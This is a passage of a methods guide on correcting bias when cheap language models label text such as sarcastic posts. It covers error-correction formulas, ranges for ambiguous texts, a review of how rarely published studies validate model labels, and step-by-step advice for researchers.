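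Both estimates and their confidence intervals need correcting for labelling errors. Egami and colleagues warn that ignoring a model's errors can bias the estimates and make the intervals invalid, even when 80% to 90% of the labels are correct. In *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, Maranca, Chung and colleagues found that even the few errors of a highly accurate image-labelling system could cause substantial bias.

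The full version of the method uses the hand-coded sample to predict what a human coder would have said, given the model's label and other facts about the text, and then uses that prediction in place of the model's label. Better predictions make the margin smaller. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) lists six free packages for this kind of correction, including dsl for R and ppi_py for Python.

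This assumes that the human labels are right. If the coders miss two of the ten sarcastic posts in the sample of 500, the method treats the model's correct labels for those posts as errors, and the corrected share falls to about 1.6%. The correction replaces the model's bias with the coders' bias, so careful coding matters more here than in an ordinary accuracy check, where a wrong human label only lowers the model's score.

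### Texts with more than one defensible label

Some texts have no single right label for the coders to find. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose a range instead of a corrected estimate. The low end counts every ambiguous text as outside the category, and the high end counts every one as inside it:

lowest share = (1/N) Σ (1 − A<sub>i</sub>) Ŷ<sub>i</sub>

highest share = (1/N) Σ [(1 − A<sub>i</sub>) Ŷ<sub>i</sub> + A<sub>i</sub>]

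N is the number of texts, Ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the label a person or model assigns to text i, and A<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that text is ambiguous and 0 if it is clear.

Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 posts are clearly sarcastic, 43,000 are clearly not, and 2,000 could be either. The share of sarcastic posts is then between 10%, if none of the ambiguous posts are sarcastic, and 14%, if all of them are. If a second group of posts had a range of 12% to 15%, the researcher could not say which group was more sarcastic. If its range were 18% to 23%, the second group would be more sarcastic however anyone read the ambiguous posts.

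Checking 50,000 posts for ambiguity by hand is impractical, so Nakamura and colleagues use the share of posts on which models disagree as a first estimate of the ambiguous share, then correct it with a random sample. The formula has the same form as Egami and colleagues', with ambiguity in place of the label. For example, models might disagree on 5% of the posts. The researcher reviews 500 posts chosen at random and finds ten that the models disagreed on but that have a clear answer under the codebook, and five that the models agreed on but that are ambiguous. The net correction is (5 − 10) / 500, or −1 percentage point, so the estimated ambiguous share is 4%.

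Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a post as ambiguous whenever the researcher can't rule out a second defensible reading, because missing an ambiguous post makes the range too narrow, while wrongly calling a clear post ambiguous only makes it wider. If many posts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful. It can also be wide relative to the size of a rare category. If 2% of posts are clearly sarcastic and another 1% are ambiguous, the high end of the range is 50% higher than the low end.

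The basic version of the range assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct. If any careful reader could see that the 490 sincere posts in the first example were sincere, the researcher would have no reason to mark them as ambiguous, so the range would not help with them. A study may therefore need both the correction and the range. Nakamura and colleagues extend their method to allow for some errors on clear texts.

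### What published studies do

Few published studies do this. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals from 2022 to September 2025. They found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, covering 50 measurement tasks in total. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of these tasks and stood in for survey respondents in the other three.

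For eight of the 50 tasks, the papers reported no validation. Five of those eight produced measurements for the paper's main analysis. Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one kind, most often a comparison with human labels or another existing measure.

The comparisons varied in quality. Some papers did not report how well their human coders agreed, and some used percent agreement without correcting for chance. Some checked only a tiny part of their data, such as 50 posts out of 68,000, which is an especially serious weakness for rare categories. In the example where the model wrongly labels 490 of 50,000 posts, a random check of 50 would find no errors about six times in ten. In those cases, the researcher would report perfect accuracy and a share one and a half times the true one.

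Many of the prompts were vague too. For 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept with only a word or short phrase, such as "offensive", without defining it. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules on what to include and exclude. By this standard, Haman's one-sentence definitions are better than common practice.

Desai and colleagues recommend several kinds of validation for each measure, because a model can agree with human labels by reproducing the coders' misunderstanding. A researcher measuring sarcasm could also test the model on posts that are harshly critical but sincere, to make sure it is not just detecting hostility. The researcher could then check whether sarcasm rises where other evidence suggests it should, for example in replies to papers that journals later retracted.

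These 27 papers are a small group and the first of their kind in these journals, so practice may have improved since. Desai and colleagues also split the papers between two coders instead of having both code every paper, and a second reading might change some of the counts. But the literature that advises researchers has a similar gap. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that test models as coders or give guidance on using them. Of the 85 that recommended using models at least under some conditions, 48 did not discuss validating the model.

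### Steps for a study with a cheap model

The sources agree on most of what a careful study should do. Applied to a researcher with 50,000 posts and a cheap model, their advice gives the following steps.

1. Write a precise definition of the category and hand-code a small random sample before choosing a model. Then review further posts on which several models disagree, and revise the rules until clearer wording no longer helps, as Nakamura and colleagues advise.

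2. Decide on the hypotheses, the models and prompts to try, and the performance the study needs, before seeing any results. Fang and colleagues want the required performance to follow from the study's purpose. A comparison of two groups that may differ by two points needs a much better model than a search for posts to read more closely.

3. Divide the hand-coded posts into three parts. Fang and colleagues use a small part to revise the prompts, 40% to 60% to compare the final candidates, and the remaining 20% to 30% to measure how well the winner does. Nobody should change the prompt after the comparison begins.

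4. Measure the model's errors separately in every group that the study will compare. Each group needs enough hand-coded posts for this, so the researcher may have to sample more heavily from small groups.

5. Use hand-coded posts with known selection probabilities to correct the estimates, and report the corrected and uncorrected figures together. These should not be posts that the researcher used to revise the prompt, since the model will probably make fewer errors on them than on the rest of the collection. If some posts remain ambiguous, report a range as well.

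6. Repeat the analysis with other models and prompts, and report every result. At ContentBench's prices, coding 50,000 posts with four of the top models would cost less than $20, so cost is no reason to rely on one.

7. Keep a record of the exact model version, prompts, settings, dates and raw answers. Fang and colleagues advise checking these records for personal information before publishing them.

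The sixth step matters because small choices can have large effects. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested typical business research tasks in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* and found that changes in wording, context or model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend deciding in advance how many models, prompts and repeated runs to use, and how to combine the labels. Averaging smooths out differences between models but doesn't remove an error they all make, so it cannot replace the hand-coded sample.

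Preregistration, or publishing the plan in advance, makes it harder to try many prompts and report only the one that gives the desired result. But a researcher can still try them in private and then preregister the one that gives that result. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that has not yet been released, because nobody can tune a prompt on it beforehand. The researcher would have to wait for the new model, though, and could not be sure in advance that it would code the texts well.

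Camuffo and colleagues rule out using a model for decisions with serious consequences for individuals, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and for concepts where disagreement between experts is itself meaningful. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers consider using only human labels when a false finding would do the most harm, such as when a study claims a new discovery. A researcher who only needs a rare category's overall share to within about one percentage point can hand-code a random sample of 1,000 of the 50,000 posts instead of using a model.
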